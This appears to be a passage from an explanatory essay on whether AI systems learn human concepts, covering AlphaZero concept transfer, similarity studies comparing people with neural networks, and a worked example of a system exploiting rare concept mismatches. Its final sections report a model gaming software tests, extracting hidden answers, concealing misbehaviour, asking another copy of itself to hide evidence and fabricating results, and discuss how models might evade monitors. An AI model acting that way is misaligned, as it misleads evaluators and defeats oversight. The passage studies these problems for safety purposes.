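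Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and looked for a direction v in its activity that satisfied

v · z(preferred, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t) for every step t

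Here z is the internal activity after t steps. If v stands for something like "active pieces", the preferred continuation has at least as much of it as the alternative at every step. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the method picks one with small weights, most of them zero.

The researchers removed the 97.6 per cent of concepts that they could not teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for those concepts better than human games did.

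Four of the world's best players then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero chose.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
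| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since only four people took part and the first puzzles may have prompted them to look for stranger moves. Still, the result suggests that people can sometimes narrow the gap by learning a system's concept from examples, even without a word for it.

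The new concepts often combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan allowed it to give up its queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. A 2023 version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, suggests that AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of its pieces than people do, and more to space and active pieces. In chess, all of these are means features. AlphaZero could therefore share people's concepts and still weigh them differently. A help-desk system that understood both speed and contentment could also weigh them differently than people do, but in that case the difference might be a mistake.

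### Comparing people's and models' sense of similarity

For systems with more human experience, researchers can compare judgements of similarity. In the odd-one-out task, a person or a model sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. A computer then looks for a short list of dimensions, such as "food" or "flying", that explains millions of these choices. It gives each object a weight of zero or more on each dimension. The similarity of two objects is the sum, over all dimensions, of one object's weight times the other's, and

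probability that A is the odd one out = exp(similarity of B and C) / sum of exp(similarity) over all three pairs

Suppose the objects are an almond, a satellite and a parrot. The satellite has a weight of 2 on flying, the parrot has a weight of 1, and no other dimension links any pair. The satellite and the parrot then have a similarity of 2 and the other pairs have a similarity of 0, so the almond is the odd one out about 79 per cent of the time. Now add a dimension for natural things, on which the almond and the parrot each have a weight of 2. Their similarity becomes 4, and the satellite is the odd one out about 87 per cent of the time. The choices are therefore evidence of which features influence whoever is choosing.

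Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used this method to compare people with VGG-16, an older network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They analysed 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects and 20 million choices calculated from the network's activity. The network's similarities between objects correlated with people's at 0.55, and the best-matched individual dimensions correlated at up to 0.80.

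Even closely matched dimensions differed on particular pictures. People's "animal" dimension covered animals consistently, but the network's was weak for some animals and strong for cages and mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals. This is the same kind of error as counting a smile as contentment. People and the network often made the same choice for different reasons, with people relying more on what objects are and the network more on how they look.

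The researchers found these differences only by comparing the network directly with people. Before that, they had used heat maps to show which parts of a picture affected each dimension, and generated pictures that strongly activated it. Both methods seemed to confirm the dimensions' names. A designer who stopped there might have accepted "animal" as an accurate label.

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gave the task to two models with far more experience of human language. ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. Both models are now old. The paper found 66 dimensions for each model and compared them with 66 for people.

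| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 | 42 | – |
| Objects sorted into the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

The match is substantial, but a correlation of 0.4 is a low threshold, since one dimension then accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in the other. The table also shows that Gemini shared more dimensions with people, but its dimensions were less useful for sorting objects into categories. People sometimes chose by colour where ChatGPT-3.5 chose by purpose, such as whether an object was protective. The models also made finer divisions, such as between livestock and wild animals.

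The way researchers measured similarity also affected the result. For 48 of the objects, Du and colleagues measured similarity in two other models, using both the models' choices and their internal activity. For Qwen2-VL, which handles pictures and text, the correlation with human similarity was 0.70 for choices and 0.42 for activity. For the language model Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. The Qwen2-VL activity came from the part of the model that processes images, so later processing may account for some of the difference. Even so, a designer who ties a score to an internal variable can't assume that the variable matches people's concepts as well as the model's answers do.

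### Which experience helps

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of experience, because the systems also differ in size, design and task. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that an image model's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it matched people's judgements, while its training data and the task it learned mattered much more. Models matched people well on food and animals, but not on sports equipment or objects connected with royalty. The researchers concluded that making models larger would probably not be enough to match people's judgements.

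Language seems to help more with some concepts than with others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. The models matched people well on areas such as emotion, but less well on what people sense or do with their bodies. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), linked GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 to its extra training on images, though the two models differ in other ways.

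The result for emotion is encouraging for a help desk, but it concerns words in general. A model can rate "contentment" as pleasant, as people do, and still fail to recognise it in a particular caller. Moral words such as "fair" raise the same problem, because people may agree that fairness is good but disagree about which refund was fair. A test of value-laden concepts should therefore include disputed cases as well as word ratings.

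Developers can also train a system directly on human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues used one set of similarity judgements to adjust how image models compared objects, and the adjusted models matched people better on two other sets. The adjustment was linear, so it could only strengthen, weaken or mix features that a model had already learned. If a model gave too much weight to mesh, for example, the adjustment could reduce that weight. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) later extends the aim to several levels of abstraction, from fine distinctions to broad ones.

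Like labels and choices, similarity judgements can't separate features that always occur together. People can also judge two things similar without caring about what they share. Someone may think a polite call and a satisfying call are much alike, yet value only the satisfying one.

What people remember depends partly on what matters to them. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which studies how people and language models trade detail for meaning, gives the example of a sentence about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground. A person might remember only a big scary dog near children, which drops the breed and adds the judgement that the dog is scary. A system that keeps whatever best predicts text might keep the breed. The researchers accept that their measures don't capture every aspect of human abstraction, so similar efficiency scores would not show that a model and a person had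 kept the same things.

### When concepts agree on 990 cases out of 1,000

A system's concept can match a person's on average and still fail completely on the cases that matter. Suppose a help-desk system can handle a call in 1,000 ways, and its concept of contentment agrees with the caller's on 990 of the results. In the other 10, an agent follows a script that makes the caller say she is delighted when she is not, and the system counts her as content.

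The system gets 10 points for a caller it counts as content, minus 1 point for every minute of the agent's time. Making a caller content takes at least 5 minutes, so it earns at most 5 points. The script takes 1 minute and earns 9. If the system considers all 1,000 options, it will choose the script, even though its concept is right in 99 per cent of cases.

A system that considers fewer options is less likely to find the script. The table shows its chance of finding the script if it draws options at random, with repeats allowed, and takes the highest-scoring one.

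| Options considered | 10 wrong in 1,000 | 1 wrong in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

Experience that cuts the disagreements from ten to one therefore lets the system consider about ten times as many options at the same risk. If the system's ability to search grows faster than its concepts improve, the risk still rises, so limits on its search remain useful.

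Ordinary testing may miss the problem. A random sample of 100 of the 1,000 options would contain none of the 10 bad ones about 35 per cent of the time. If the sample contained one, the system would still score 99 per cent, and a developer might put the error down to noise. A better test would be to find the options that the system rates unusually highly and ask people about those.

Language models have an advantage here because they learn from human writing. In photographs, unhappy people who smile may look much like happy ones, but people write a great deal about forced smiles, polite lies and customers who say "fine" and never come back. Exceptions often make a story worth telling. Training on language could therefore teach a system about many cases that separate the endorsed feature from the incidental one but are rare in everyday records. It helps less with cases that nobody has met or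 imagined, and a capable system might create some of those itself.

### Knowing what people want without doing it

Even a perfect concept of contentment would not make a system pursue contentment. The system could use the concept to predict what callers will say, while choosing the actions that get the most happy clicks. More experience of people might then make it better both at predicting what callers will say and at getting happy clicks.

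Software tests provide a current example. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating if it gets a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its draft submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

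The estimate of what the model can do depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measure. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours shows how far a score can depart from what its designers meant to measure. It doesn't show how often Sol cheated, because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat.

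Some evidence suggests that Sol could tell this behaviour was unwanted. When a task forbade a method, the model was given that rule as part of the task. METR reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, based on METR's own observations and on incidents OpenAI shared. In some of those incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. R&D World quotes OpenAI's system card as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Fabricating a convincing result requires some idea of what a real one looks like.

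Concealment is still only indirect evidence. A system might hide an action because it predicts that a monitor will object, without representing why people object. The help-desk system could delete complaints because it has learned that they lower its score, with no concept of the harm behind them. It would have learned what supervisors punish, which is closer to the concept of approval than to that of contentment.

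Researchers could test this more directly by describing a submission to the model in a separate conversation and asking whether the person who set the task would accept it. The examples should include exploits unlike any in the model's training. If the model reliably rejected them but used the same exploits in its own work, a missing concept could not explain the cheating. Researchers could also examine the model's internal activity while it cheated, for instance with the Jacobian lens described earlier.

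If the model passed such a test, its knowledge could still be useful. Developers could have one copy judge another's work, or train the model on its own judgements of what counts as cheating. Either approach would bring back the 990-in-1,000 problem, because the copy doing the work would have a reason to look for exploits that the judge accepts.

METR finds it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved visibly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less of this behaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A better grasp of human concepts could reduce visible misbehaviour either by helping a model do what people want or by helping it predict what they will notice. METR says that ordinary tests before release cannot distinguish these two explanations, and that doing so would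 require deep access to a developer's internal systems. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.
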